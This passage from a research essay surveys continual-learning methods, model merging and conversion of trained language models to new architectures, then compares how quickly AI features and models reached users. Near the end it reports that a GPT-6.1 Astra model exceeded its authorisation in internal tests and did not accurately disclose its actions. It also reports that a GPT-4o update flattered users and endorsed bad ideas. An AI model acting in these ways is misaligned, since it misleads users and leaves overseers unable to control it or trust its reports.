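*Nested Learning* (2025), from the same Google group, uses parts that update at a range of speeds instead of the changing memory and fixed core in Titans. Its Hope architecture has a chain of blocks in place of the usual feedforward layers. Each block collects gradients over a stretch of text, then updates its weights once. One block might update every thousand tokens and another every hundred thousand. Fast blocks can pick up details of the current text, while slow blocks retain useful information for longer. Hope also replaces attention with a version of the Titans memory that can modify its own update rule, including its keys, values and rate of forgetting.

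*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes two ways the researchers tested these ideas. The full Hope model, trained from random weights, performed better than transformers and Titans on standard language benchmarks. After fine-tuning, it correctly answered more than 90% of questions about facts scattered through 10 million tokens. Transformers remained better at recall from short texts and at finding a single fact in a long one, tasks where exact access to earlier words helps.

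For the other test, the researchers kept the attention layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model and replaced only its feedforward layers with the updating blocks. After a further 15 billion tokens of training, the converted model learned new categories in sequence with less forgetting than standard in-context learning and several other methods. It also had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. The second language largely displaced the first with standard in-context learning, but with blocks that updated at three speeds, the model retained the first almost as well as if it had never studied the second.

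The evidence most relevant to continual learning therefore comes from a converted model about six times the size of the one trained from scratch. This is evidence that such a mechanism does not require a new model. The comparison was not controlled, though, because the models also differed in their training data and in whether they kept attention. The conversion still involved training on 15 billion tokens, a much larger intervention than fitting an adapter.

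Neither version eliminates forgetting. *Nested Learning* treats forgetting as a natural result of compression, because a network of limited size must lose some stored information to make room for new information. On that view, updating at several speeds gives better control over what the model loses and when. As experience accumulates, developers would still have to choose between enlarging the memory and having it cover a shorter span of experience.

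### Pretraining a model so that it can learn later

The extra machinery in Titans and Hope may not be necessary. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) lets a model learn from a long text the way it did in pretraining, by predicting each next token and updating some of its weights. Because the weights store the content of the text, the model does not have to look back at every earlier token, and its response time stays constant as the text grows. At 128,000 tokens, it runs 2.7 times as fast as a transformer with full attention. It also keeps predicting better than full attention as texts grow longer, while competing designs fall behind.

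This performance depends on the starting weights. Ordinary pretraining looks for weights that predict well immediately. The new method looks for weights that predict well after the model has updated them on the text it is reading. With a single update, the quantity to minimise would be

L_later(θ − η∇L_earlier(θ)),

where L_earlier is the loss on the text already read and L_later is the loss on what follows. Training in this way is called meta-learning, because it improves the model's capacity to learn as well as what it knows. The update step itself would run on any transformer, but an ordinary model's weights have not been prepared for it. A shorter second stage of training might prepare a finished model, and the method would then be another conversion.

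### Testing eight methods on the same model

Most of these experiments compare a new method with a few others on tasks that suit the new one. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) instead ran eight methods through the same series of tests on Qwen3-8B. Two of them change the model's instructions but not its weights. Four update all the weights, through ordinary fine-tuning, self-distillation or reinforcement learning. The remaining two store compressed information in small trained parts or make temporary updates for each input.

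The researchers trained each method in stages and tested it on every task after every stage. If R(i, j) is the score on task j after stage i, and K is the last stage, forgetting shows up as a negative average of

R(K, k) − R(k, k)

over the earlier tasks k. They also measured how much earlier training helped with tasks the model had not yet reached. That second measure is closer to what Byrnes means by continual learning, because it rewards knowledge that carries over.

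In one test, the methods adapted the model to tool use, then financial questions, then biology. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions, raised the finance score by almost 40 points, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. Only self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above the original model's.

Self-distillation lost its advantage when old facts became false. Using monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, the researchers used each method to train the model on 500 changed facts at each stage, then tested it on a separate set of unchanged facts. With self-distillation, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 after the first update to 0.15 after the third. Reinforcement learning with a method called GRPO raised scores on changed facts by an average of 1.6 points above the original model without the same loss on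 unchanged facts.

This poor result contradicts Shenfeld and colleagues less directly than it may seem to. They taught facts about new events, which did not replace anything. The newer study also changed the method by using the model from each stage as the teacher for the next. A teacher that still has last month's facts is a poor guide to what has changed since. The comparison does show that protecting old knowledge from accidental damage can also make it harder to correct.

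The ranking changed again when the model had to predict from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise in the next 30 days. GRPO, which had handled changed facts well, got worse because it reinforced whatever happened to be rewarded in very noisy data. Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years. Share prices are hard to predict, and results from one period of market history are weak evidence of which method learns best.

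A final test used chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. An 8-billion-weight model failed every chain of more than one step. After fine-tuning on successful attempts by a stronger model, it completed 40% of three-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. A 32-billion-weight model with its weights frozen improved from 32.4% to 46.5% on three-step chains when given a written playbook of lessons from earlier attempts. Because the smaller model learned from another model's attempts, its gain is stronger evidence that skills can be copied between models than that a model can learn from its own use.

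Except for the email test, these results all come from one small model with its reasoning mode switched off, and larger models may behave differently. Still, no method did well at everything, and each method's failures followed from how it works. The first continual-learning feature in a commercial model may well be good at one kind of learning and poor at others. That would fit Patel's and Greenblatt's expectation of a weak early version better than the forecast of a mature one.

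### Combining what separate copies have learned

If a million copies each learn something different, a developer who wants one improved model has to bring the changes together. The simplest way is to subtract the original weights from each copy's weights and add all the differences to the original:

θ_merged = θ_0 + (θ_1 − θ_0) + (θ_2 − θ_0) + …

Adding together the weight changes from separate copies of a model takes very little compute, because it involves arithmetic and no training. It works if the copies changed different weights, or changed the same ones compatibly. But if two copies each raised a weight by 0.2, the sum raises it by 0.4, which may be too much for both. If one copy raised the weight and the other lowered it, the changes cancel and both lessons may be lost. Averaging the changes avoids the overshoot but weakens anything that only one copy learned.

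*When Muon Meets Task Interference* (2026) traces this problem and catastrophic forgetting to the same mathematical term, which measures how far an update for one task shifts the model's outputs on another. Progress in learning tasks one after another should therefore help with merging them afterwards, and vice versa. There is some evidence for this. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) reports strong interference between conventionally trained experts (copies of a model, each fine-tuned on one subject) in science, medicine and finance. The interference grew with each expert added. The merged experts interfered less when they were trained with a technique meant to reduce forgetting, which confined each expert's changes to directions that the original model barely used.

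Results for facts are discouraging. Back and colleagues trained a separate adapter on each of 15 research papers and merged the adapters needed to answer a question. Answers were best with one adapter and got worse with each one added, up to five, even though the merged set always included the adapters for the relevant papers. With perfect selection of the right adapter, many small, separate adapters held more than a single large one with the same total number of weights. When an ordinary similarity search chose the adapter, the separate adapters could do worse than one adapter trained on everything.

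Better preparation considerably improves merged models. In image recognition, *Rethinking Expert Training for Model Merging with Prompt Learning* (2026) found that a simple merger of 20 adapters kept about 70% of the accuracy the experts had separately. When the experts were trained differently, even simple mergers kept more than 93%. Xie, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Does Not Require Uniform LoRA Ranks*, trained 36 language-model experts in mathematics, instruction following and languages other than English. They found that some popular merging methods keep the largest changes and discard smaller ones that would have helped. Choosing changes by their effect on the loss preserved the contributions of all three subjects. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) reports a merged language model that outperformed the experts it came from, after an extra stage that adapted each expert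 before the merger.

These successes involve a few experts, or a few dozen at most, and skills that the original model usually had to some degree. The model's existing skill may matter more than the number of experts. According to *Will it Merge?* (2026), merging does less damage on tasks where the original model was already accurate. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) reports that image-recognition experts merge less well the longer they train. Continual learning is supposed to add abilities that the original model lacked, through long experience, so for both reasons it would produce the updates that are hardest to merge.

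A working fleet would also produce updates continuously. *Robust and Efficient Continual Model Merging via Global Singular Subspace Separation* (2026) studies the case where updates arrive one at a time and the developer can no longer access the earlier models. Each merge then builds on the result of the last, so small errors can accumulate.

Developers could avoid merging weights by collecting the copies' experiences and training one model on all of them, but training on many tasks together can also cause conflicts. When Akyürek and colleagues trained one adapter on many ARC puzzles, accuracy was about a quarter lower than with separate adapters. On BIG-Bench Hard, the shared adapter did better than separate ones because the tasks were easy to tell apart and some of them taught related skills. A consultant's and an accountant's experience might combine equally well, but nobody has tested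 this with thousands of occupations. Pooling experience would also require a round of training and testing for every release. The fleet would then improve in weekly or monthly steps, much as Kokotajlo described, and each step would include only the lessons the model retained from the combined training.

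## Experiments that convert a trained model to a new architecture instead of starting over

Researchers have tested several designs both by pretraining models from random weights and by converting models that were already trained. These designs include sparse memory layers, built-in retrieval, recurrent layers, loops, byte-level input and a different way of generating text. Most conversions used about 3% or less of the text used in a full pretraining run. The converted models usually scored close to the originals if they kept most of the original layers. There is less evidence that conversion can add an ability the original lacked.

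### RETRO, which DeepMind built both ways

DeepMind's RETRO (Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer) is an early case and a convenient one, because its developers reached the same design from random weights and from a finished model. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, gave a language model a database of up to 2 trillion tokens. Retrieval software usually pastes what it finds into the context window. RETRO passes it to new layers inside the network instead:

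1. As in ordinary retrieval, software divides the text that the model is reading into chunks, here of 64 tokens, and finds passages with similar vectors in the database. Each passage comes with the 64 tokens that followed it in its original document.
2. A new encoder turns the passages into vectors that the main model can use.
3. At every third layer, starting from the sixth, a new cross-attention step brings these vectors in while the model predicts the next chunk.

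Ordinary attention relates a token to earlier tokens in the same text, whereas cross-attention relates it to text from somewhere else. Suppose h is the model's vector for the current token, and each row of Y is the vector for one retrieved token. The new step computes

h_new = h + softmax(YKQᵀh) · YV,

where K, Q and V are matrices that training adjusts. The product YKQᵀh gives every retrieved token a relevance score, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The step then adds an average of the retrieved content, weighted by these shares, to h. If a developer switches the step off, h stays as it was.

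RETRO models trained from scratch predicted text about as well as ordinary models with ten times as many weights. Some of that gain came from copying parts of the test texts that were also in the database. Retrieval barely helped with summaries and did not help with mathematics problems.

For the fitted version, Borgeaud and colleagues froze ordinary trained transformers and trained only the cross-attention and the encoder, which held less than 10% of the weights in the 7-billion-weight model. They used 6 million text sequences (about 12 billion tokens), 3% of the amount used in pretraining. The fitted models soon outperformed the originals and came close to the RETRO models trained from scratch. With retrieval off, they performed exactly as the originals did. On one small dataset, only fitting worked, because a RETRO model trained on it from random weights overfitted, meaning it learned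 the training text too closely.

kNN-LM, a simpler add-on, did almost as well on that dataset. It leaves the network unchanged and mixes the network's predictions with the words that followed similar passages in the database. With Wikipedia as the database, kNN-LM reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 22.96 to 19.54, while the fitted RETRO reached 18.97. RETRO's new layers helped more with larger databases, which kNN-LM cannot easily handle because it stores a vector for every token. With 174 billion tokens of web text, RETRO's perplexity fell to 10.23, although overlap with the test text probably accounts for some of that drop.

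### How an old model teaches a new architecture

RETRO keeps the entire original network. Replacing part of a network is harder because the later layers have learned to work with that part's output. Researchers often deal with this through distillation, in which they train a model with the new architecture (the student) to imitate the original model (the teacher).

A teacher provides more information than ordinary text does. A page of text shows only that the next word was "cat", for example, but a teacher might give "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 30%, and the student can learn from both numbers. Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024), in *The Mamba in the Llama*, had the teacher write answers to a large set of prompts. They then trained the student to minimise, at each token,

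−log p_S(y) + 0.1 × KL(p_T, p_S),

where y is the token that the teacher wrote, and p_S and p_T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities. KL is a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it equals zero when they match. The first term therefore rewards the student for reproducing the teacher's answer, and the second for also giving similar probabilities to the alternatives.

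In at least one experiment, converting a model with little compute depended on reusing its old weights as well as training it to imitate a teacher. Wang and colleagues kept the same teacher and training procedure but started the new layers from random weights. The student scored 26% on MMLU, a broad test with four options per question, which is about what guessing would give. When the new layers started with weights copied from the layers they replaced, the student scored 48%.

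### From attention to recurrent layers

The new layers in that experiment were Mamba layers, a kind of recurrent layer. Attention looks back at every earlier token, so each new token takes more work as a text gets longer. A recurrent layer keeps a summary of fixed size, h, and updates it with each token:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_tᵀ h_t.

Here x_t is the new content and y_t is the output. A_t controls how much of the old summary remains, B_t controls how the new content enters it, and C_t controls what the layer reads out.

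This recurrence has a lot in common with attention. An attention layer computes three vectors for each token, called the value, the key and the query. The value holds the token's content. The layer compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to set how much of each earlier value to use. Without the softmax function, attention becomes a recurrence like the one above, with the value as x, the key as B and the query as C. The conversion can therefore copy the weights that produce these three vectors directly into the new layer, but it has to learn A and the size of each update from scratch.

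Removing the softmax function alone gives poor results, so Wang and colleagues also enlarged the summary and trained the new layers. They started from a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, replaced half of its attention layers, trained the result, and then replaced half of the remaining ones. At first they kept the feedforward layers frozen because they assumed those layers hold most of the model's knowledge. A conversion took about 20 billion tokens and less than five days on eight chips.

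The loss grew as they removed more attention layers. On MT-Bench, a chat test with scores up to 10, the original model scored 8.0. The converted model scored 7.35 when it kept half of its attention layers, 6.9 with a quarter and 6.5 with an eighth. A version with a newer type of Mamba layer and no attention scored 5.6.

Wang and colleagues compared their converted models with Falcon Mamba, a purely recurrent model that another group trained from scratch on more than 5 trillion tokens. Falcon Mamba scored 6.4 on the chat test, well below the half-converted model. It also scored lower on GSM8K, the set of math word problems (41% versus 68%), but was slightly ahead on MMLU. However, the half-converted model still had half of its attention layers and everything it had inherited from Meta's original training. The version without attention, which is closer to Falcon Mamba's design, did worse than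 Falcon Mamba on both the chat test and MMLU. In this case, conversion worked well for producing a mixture of the old and new designs, but not for producing the new design by itself.

### From a fixed stack of layers to a loop

An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once. A depth-recurrent model passes it through some of the layers repeatedly, so the model can use more computation on a hard problem without writing out its reasoning. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) converted pretrained transformers into depth-recurrent models in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*. They used a few early layers to read the input and a few late layers to produce the output, and looped a block of layers between them. They dropped some of the other layers to save computation.

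Layers can work in this unfamiliar order because each one adds its result to a shared running vector. A block can therefore take its own output as input, though it needs training to use it well.

McLeish and colleagues also made the most direct comparison between converting a model and training one from scratch. They trained two looped models of the same design on 120 billion tokens each. One began with layers from Llama 3.2, a model with about a billion weights, and the other began with random weights. The Llama-based model soon had a lower prediction error, which stayed lower through the end of training. By extending the two curves, the researchers estimated that the model with random weights would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up, about eight times as many as each model was trained on. That is a long extrapolation, and they think the true figure is higher. If the curves eventually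 meet, reusing the old weights saves a lot of training but doesn't give the converted model a permanent advantage.

In another experiment, the researchers converted TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights and had already been trained on 3 trillion tokens. They kept 16 of its 22 layers. They first trained the converted model on 26 billion tokens of ordinary web text to repair the damage from removing layers, then on another 26 billion tokens that included instructions and mathematics. Without the repair stage, the model scored about 12 points lower on an easy set of school science questions.

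The converted model scored 51.2% on GSM8K. The original TinyLlama scored 45.2% after the same extra training, and the two were about equal on most general tests. But the converted model needed 32 passes through its loop to reach 51.2%, which by layer count is 12 times the original's computation per token. With one pass, it scored 26.5%.

A later conversion needed much less training of the original weights. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, Shapiro (2026) added a loop to a Qwen model with half a billion weights. One version trained 180 million weights, and another froze the original model and trained only 6 million new ones. On a task in which each trip around the loop should complete one step, the first version scored 84.0% and the frozen one 83.8%. The frozen version did better on problems of up to 11 steps and worse on longer ones. The loop was at least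 70% accurate on problems of up to 18 steps, about 1.5 times as long as those in training. McLeish and colleagues had listed solving problems harder than those in training as unsolved, so this is some progress, though on one narrow task.

Work on looped models has thus moved quickly from full retraining towards add-ons. In early 2025, a team including McLeish pretrained a looped model called Huginn on 800 billion tokens. That November, McLeish and colleagues, several of them from the Huginn team, converted existing models using about 50 billion tokens. By August 2026, Shapiro had a version that left the original weights unchanged. The models also became smaller each time, so it is too early to conclude that a leading model could gain a useful loop with as little training.

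### From tokens to bytes

A model that reads tokens has no direct access to the letters inside them, which makes some spelling tasks hard. Byte-level models read the individual bytes that store text. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, into a byte-level model. They kept its transformer and added a small new network on each side. The input network groups bytes into patches about the size of the old tokens, and the output network turns the transformer's predictions back into bytes.

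The researchers converted the model in two stages. In the first, which used 9.8 billion tokens, they froze the transformer and distilled the old input and output parts into the new ones. The new input network learned to produce patches that had the same effect on the transformer's first four layers as the old tokens. The new output network learned to match the old probabilities. For example, if Olmo 3 gave the token "cat" a probability of 10%, the probabilities Bolmo gave to "c", "a", "t" and the end of the patch should multiply to 10%. In the second stage, they trained the whole model on another 39.3 billion tokens.

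Minixhofer and colleagues estimate that conversion takes less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. That figure covers only the second stage; including the first would bring it to slightly over 1%.

Bolmo scored 75.1% on tests about the characters in text, compared with 56.0% for Olmo 3. Its training data included similar exercises, which explains some of the gain, but Olmo 3 still did worse after training on the same data. Coding scores improved slightly, while mathematics scores fell from 55.3% to 48.9%. The researchers attribute most of Bolmo's remaining losses to the extra training rather than the change of architecture.

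Bolmo also did better than three byte-level models trained from scratch in nearly every category, but those models had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of conversion. Minixhofer and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the gap arises because developers constantly improve the data and training methods of ordinary models. A converted model inherits those improvements, while a separate line of byte-level models cannot keep up without a large investment.

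A converted model can sometimes also inherit abilities that developers later add to the original. The researchers took a version of Olmo 3 trained to follow instructions, subtracted the base model's transformer weights from its transformer weights, and added the difference to Bolmo, the converted model. Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1% to 67.4% without further training, about the same as the instruction-trained Olmo 3's 66.9%. This does not work for every model, because the new input and output networks must remain compatible with the changed transformer. Where it does work, developers would not have to repeat all of the original model's post-training.

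### From next-word prediction to diffusion

Most language models write one token at a time, from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at once over repeated rounds, which can be faster. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) converted two left-to-right models from the Ling family, with 16 billion and 100 billion weights, into diffusion models. The 100-billion-weight conversion is by far the largest discussed here.

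One research team converted an ordinary language model into a diffusion model by keeping the trained weights and changing the training objective and the rule for which tokens the model may look at. They made the change gradually because an abrupt switch often makes training unstable and badly damages the model's knowledge. An ordinary language model can be treated as a diffusion model that fills in blocks of one token, so the team started there and increased the block size to 4, 32, 64 and finally 4,096 tokens. They trained for a long time at that size, then reduced it again to make the model efficient to use.

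Across a wide range of benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 64.3, compared with 65.8 for its parent, and the larger model averaged 73.2, compared with 72.2 for its parent. Bie and colleagues did their own post-training, so the larger model's one-point gain may have nothing to do with diffusion. There were larger losses on some individual benchmarks, including a set of logic puzzles on which the smaller model fell from 79.9 to 64.2 and the larger from 87.6 to 82.3. A preview version of the larger model had averaged only 66.0, which fits Greenblatt's expectation that a weak version of a technology usually comes first.

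This conversion was probably more expensive than the others. Bie and colleagues tried a data-saving technique, but it worked only with fewer than 100 billion tokens, so they left it out of the main conversion.

In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had earlier trained a diffusion model with 8 billion weights from scratch. They describe it as competitive with the Llama 3 model of the same size at learning from examples in the context window. It also did better than GPT-4o at completing poems in reverse. Ordinary models often have trouble recalling in one direction what they learned in the other, so reverse completion is the kind of ability that might justify a new architecture. The benchmarks for LLaDA2.0 include no comparable test, so its good averages do not show whether a converted model gains the same ability.

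### The cost of the conversions and the missing failures

The table shows one or two representative scores for each conversion. The tests differ, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Conversion | Kept from the trained model | New or replaced | Tokens used | Original score and converted score | Counterpart trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in retrieval, up to 7 billion weights (Borgeaud and colleagues) | Everything, frozen | Added cross-attention and an encoder | About 12 billion, 3% of pretraining | Better prediction than the original | Slightly better than the fitted version |
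| Attention to recurrent layers, 8 billion weights (Wang and colleagues) | Feedforward layers and half of the attention layers | Half of the attention layers, using their old weights | About 20 billion | Chat: 8.0 and 7.35 | Falcon Mamba: 6.4, after over 5 trillion tokens |
| Fixed to variable depth, 1.1 billion weights (McLeish and colleagues) | 16 of 22 layers | A loop, with 6 layers removed | 52 billion, 1.7% of pretraining | Math word problems: 45.2 and 51.2 | Huginn: the converted model beat its published score by 10% |
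| Tokens to bytes, 7 billion weights (Minixhofer and colleagues) | The transformer | Input and output networks | 49 billion, about 1% of a typical run | Mathematics: 55.3 and 48.9. Characters: 56.0 and 75.1 | Best of three byte-level models: 35.8 and 49.3 |
| Next-word prediction to diffusion, 100 billion weights (Bie and colleagues) | The trained weights | Training objective and attention rule | Probably over 100 billion | Average: 72.2 and 73.2 | None near this size. Earlier ones had up to about 8 billion weights |

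If a leading model needed the same share of tokens, converting it would add only a few days to a 100-day pretraining run, even at 3%. That would remove most of the retraining delay in Davidson's growth model for any design developers could reach by conversion. They would still need time for research, post-training and safety tests. The share of tokens understates how much computation some designs need. TinyLlama's training averaged up to four passes through the loop, which took about 1.8 times as much computation per token as training the original would have.

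Nobody knows whether the share stays constant as models grow, but some evidence suggests that larger models are easier to convert. The larger LLaDA2.0 model performed better relative to its parent than the smaller one did. When Minixhofer and colleagues skipped the careful first stage, a model with 7 billion weights lost less performance than one with 1 billion. Each comparison involves only two sizes, so the evidence is weak.

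These cases are also weak evidence of how often conversion succeeds, because researchers seldom publish failed conversions. A few disappointing results have appeared. When an earlier team distilled a small transformer into a design called Hyena, perplexity rose from 51 to 121. Another team made looped models that got worse when they ran the loop more times.

Developers also choose designs that suit conversion. Minixhofer and colleagues used their quick first stage to screen architectures, assuming that any design that could not imitate the old model by the end of that stage would never be good enough. They also let Bolmo look one byte ahead when it divides up a prompt, because otherwise it could not reproduce the old token boundaries properly. These choices are sensible, but they favour designs that resemble the old one. A very different architecture might fail such a test and still do well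 with full retraining.

### Parts joined late and parts trained together

A part added to a trained model might never work as well as one trained alongside it. Researchers can examine this in models that handle both text and images, because developers often build them by connecting a separately trained image network to a language model.

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models to compare two layouts. In "late fusion", a separate network processes the images before they are combined with the text. In "early fusion", one transformer processes images and text together almost from the start. "Late" refers to a position in the network, not to when images were added to training, and the researchers trained both kinds from scratch on text and images together.

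For both layouts, the prediction error L fell with training compute C at nearly the same rate:

L ∝ C^(−0.049).

Ten times as much compute reduced the error by about 11%. In small models, early fusion had slightly lower error than late fusion, which uses a separate image network, but this advantage faded as the models grew. The two differed mainly in the ideal number of weights for a given amount of compute, C, which grew in proportion to C^0.526 for early fusion and C^0.636 for late fusion. With a thousand times more compute, the ideal early-fusion model would be about 38 times larger and the ideal late-fusion model about 81 times larger. Early fusion also trained faster and used less memory.

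Joint training may still divide work within a model better than a designer would. Shukor and colleagues found that models with groups of specialised subnetworks did better when they learned which subnetwork should handle each piece of input than when the researchers assigned some subnetworks to images and others to text. Even without assigned roles, many of the subnetworks came to specialise in images or text. Attaching a module fixes part of this division in advance, which could reduce performance even if the module itself is good.

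None of these experiments tests parts that were trained separately. Shukor and colleagues note that connecting pretrained parts takes remarkably little data, but that the parts may bring biases that keep the combined model from making full use of text and images together. RETRO is a better test of adding parts later, because DeepMind trained the same new layers in two ways, once along with the rest of the network and once after the rest was already trained. Adding them later made performance only slightly worse. However, retrieval supplies text, which the old model could already process, and a less familiar kind of input might be harder to add.

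Comparisons this closely matched are rare. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) describes RETRO and GPT models pretrained on the same 330 billion tokens with the same schedule, but comparing them measures the benefit of retrieval, not how much performance is lost by adding it after pretraining. Measuring that loss for recurrent layers, byte-level input or diffusion would require training the new architecture from scratch on everything the converted model had seen, including the original model's pretraining data. Conversion is meant to avoid a training run that large.

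### New abilities and unfamiliar designs

Apart from the larger LLaDA2.0 model, the converted models had at most 16 billion weights. Most of the conversions also aimed to preserve an ability while changing something else. Recurrent layers and diffusion are mainly ways to make a model faster, so the best result to expect is normally the old model's score at a higher speed.

Among the converted models that gained an ability, RETRO gained it from its database, Bolmo from further training on bytes, and TinyLlama from extra computation for each answer. None of these gains came from distillation, since a student that copies its teacher perfectly can do only what the teacher can. A conversion for continual learning would also need training that taught the model to use its new parts. The Llama variant of Hope, which went through such training, is encouraging, but it is only one model, with 8 billion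 weights.

All of the conversions also relied on internal vectors that the old and new parts could share. A looped block can take its own output as input because the original layers already used a common format, and Bolmo's new input network had to imitate the old tokens closely. The test with randomly initialized Mamba layers shows how much can be lost when even one type of layer starts from scratch.

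The brain-like system Byrnes expects might not be able to use a language model's weights. A language model could still write training material for it or act as its teacher, but this would save less training than copying weights does, and the system would learn by imitation, which Byrnes considers the main weakness of language models. Developers would probably have to train the new system from scratch, which would take little time only if Byrnes is also right about how little compute it needs.

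## The record of deployed systems: how fast additions and new models reached users

Release dates offer little evidence that add-ons reach users faster than new models, even though add-ons don't require a model launch. OpenAI took almost seven months to bring ChatGPT's memory feature, a software add-on, from its first test to free users, yet in April 2025 it replaced the weights of ChatGPT's main model for hundreds of millions of people in about two days. The cost of running a new system and the amount of testing it needs seem to affect the speed of release more than whether its weights are new.

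### Five release histories

The table compares five cases by four dates and by what the developer had to train. The first date is that of the earliest public demonstration, which may come well after the idea began to work inside a company.

| Case | What the developer had to train | First shown | First major product | General availability | Adoption by rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's memory | Little or nothing | 2020, as retrieval | February 2024, as a test | September 2024, including free users | Google in November 2024, Anthropic in September 2025 |
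| Reasoning training | An already pretrained model | September 2024 | September 2024 | January 2025, including free users | DeepSeek in November 2024 (preview) and January 2025 |
| Transformer | A new model from random weights | June 2017 | October 2019, in Google Search | December 2019, in over 70 languages | OpenAI in June 2018, for research |
| GPT-4o update | The existing model | April 2025 | April 2025 | About a day later | None, as OpenAI withdrew it |
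| GPT-6 Astra | A new model, in OpenAI's largest training run | August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Most paying users within days, free users excluded | No single technique to copy |

Memory was the easiest of these additions to build but among the slowest to reach users. Its closest research precedent is retrieval, which Meta researchers introduced in 2020. The publication Transformer reports that it interested mostly academics because companies were focused on making their models bigger. OpenAI began testing ChatGPT's memory with a small group in February 2024. It gave the feature to paying subscribers in April, though not in Europe or South Korea, and to free users in September. Anthropic offered business customers its own version a year later. The feature needs little more than saved notes and instructions for using them, so the delay probably had more to do with privacy and product design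 than with research.

Reasoning training spread faster, although it changes a model's weights. OpenAI gave paying subscribers a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, initially limited to 30 messages a week. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later. It published the weights of the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's release. That is close to Zvi Mowshowitz's estimate that companies needed about four months to implement the idea once they knew it worked.

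DeepSeek then passed the ability on to smaller models that already existed. It collected about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning examples produced with the help of R1, and fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on them. The 32-billion-weight Qwen model then scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% for a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning instead.

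This is the closest precedent for upgrading models that are already in service. It still required training R1 first, from a base model with 671 billion weights. Developers also can't replace open models on other people's computers, so anyone running an old copy had to download the new one.

The transformer took years to replace recurrent networks, and training time does not explain the delay. In 2017 Google's researchers trained the larger of their transformer translation models in three and a half days on eight chips. More than two years later, Google added a transformer called BERT to its search engine and had to use specialised chips to serve some of the results. In mid-2020, Google Translate still used a transformer to process the source sentence but a recurrent network to produce the translation, because the recurrent network ran much faster and did the job about as well. Laboratories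 might recognise a promising architecture sooner today, as Scott Alexander expects, but they would still have to make it cheap enough to serve.

The GPT-4o update was the fastest rollout of the five. OpenAI began replacing the model, then ChatGPT's default, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and on the 28th it began restoring the old weights, which took about 24 hours. Changing the instructions, which was an add-on, was only about a day faster than restoring the weights. The update did not greatly improve the model's capability, so it was not a fleet-wide jump, but it showed that a provider can replace the weights behind a service fast enough to produce one.

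### Astra's staged release

GPT-6 Astra is a better test of how a large gain reaches users. OpenAI built it with its largest training run to date, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a "critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI moved many of Astra's training and testing jobs to stricter security and paused the rest until they could be moved too. It confirmed the "critical" designation on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had given a model that designation.

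The release two days later came in stages. A limited set of organisations, including some cybersecurity customers, got access first. Business customers and subscribers to the $100 and $200 Pro plans followed a day later (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). By the morning of 5 September in China, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced access for all Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users in ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex, according to the Chinese report *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱”* (凤凰网, 2026). Subscribers had complained about this short wait. Altman called the launch messy, and OpenAI gave paying users an extra reset of their usage allowance for each day they went without the model.

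Most ChatGPT users do not pay, however, and Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI excluded both the free tier and the cheapest paid plan. Free users had never received the previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, either. They got a lighter related model, Luna, about a month after Sol's launch, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available*. So a large improvement in the best model can reach paying customers within days while most people still use a weaker one. Whether the improvement has then reached most of the fleet depends partly on whether one counts users or running copies, since heavy users on expensive plans run many more copies than occasional free users do.

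OpenAI had planned to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it in late September because, in internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond what it was authorised to do and did not accurately disclose its actions. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that this time developers and Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users of Work and Codex got access on launch day.

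### Computing capacity, integration, safety tests and rivals

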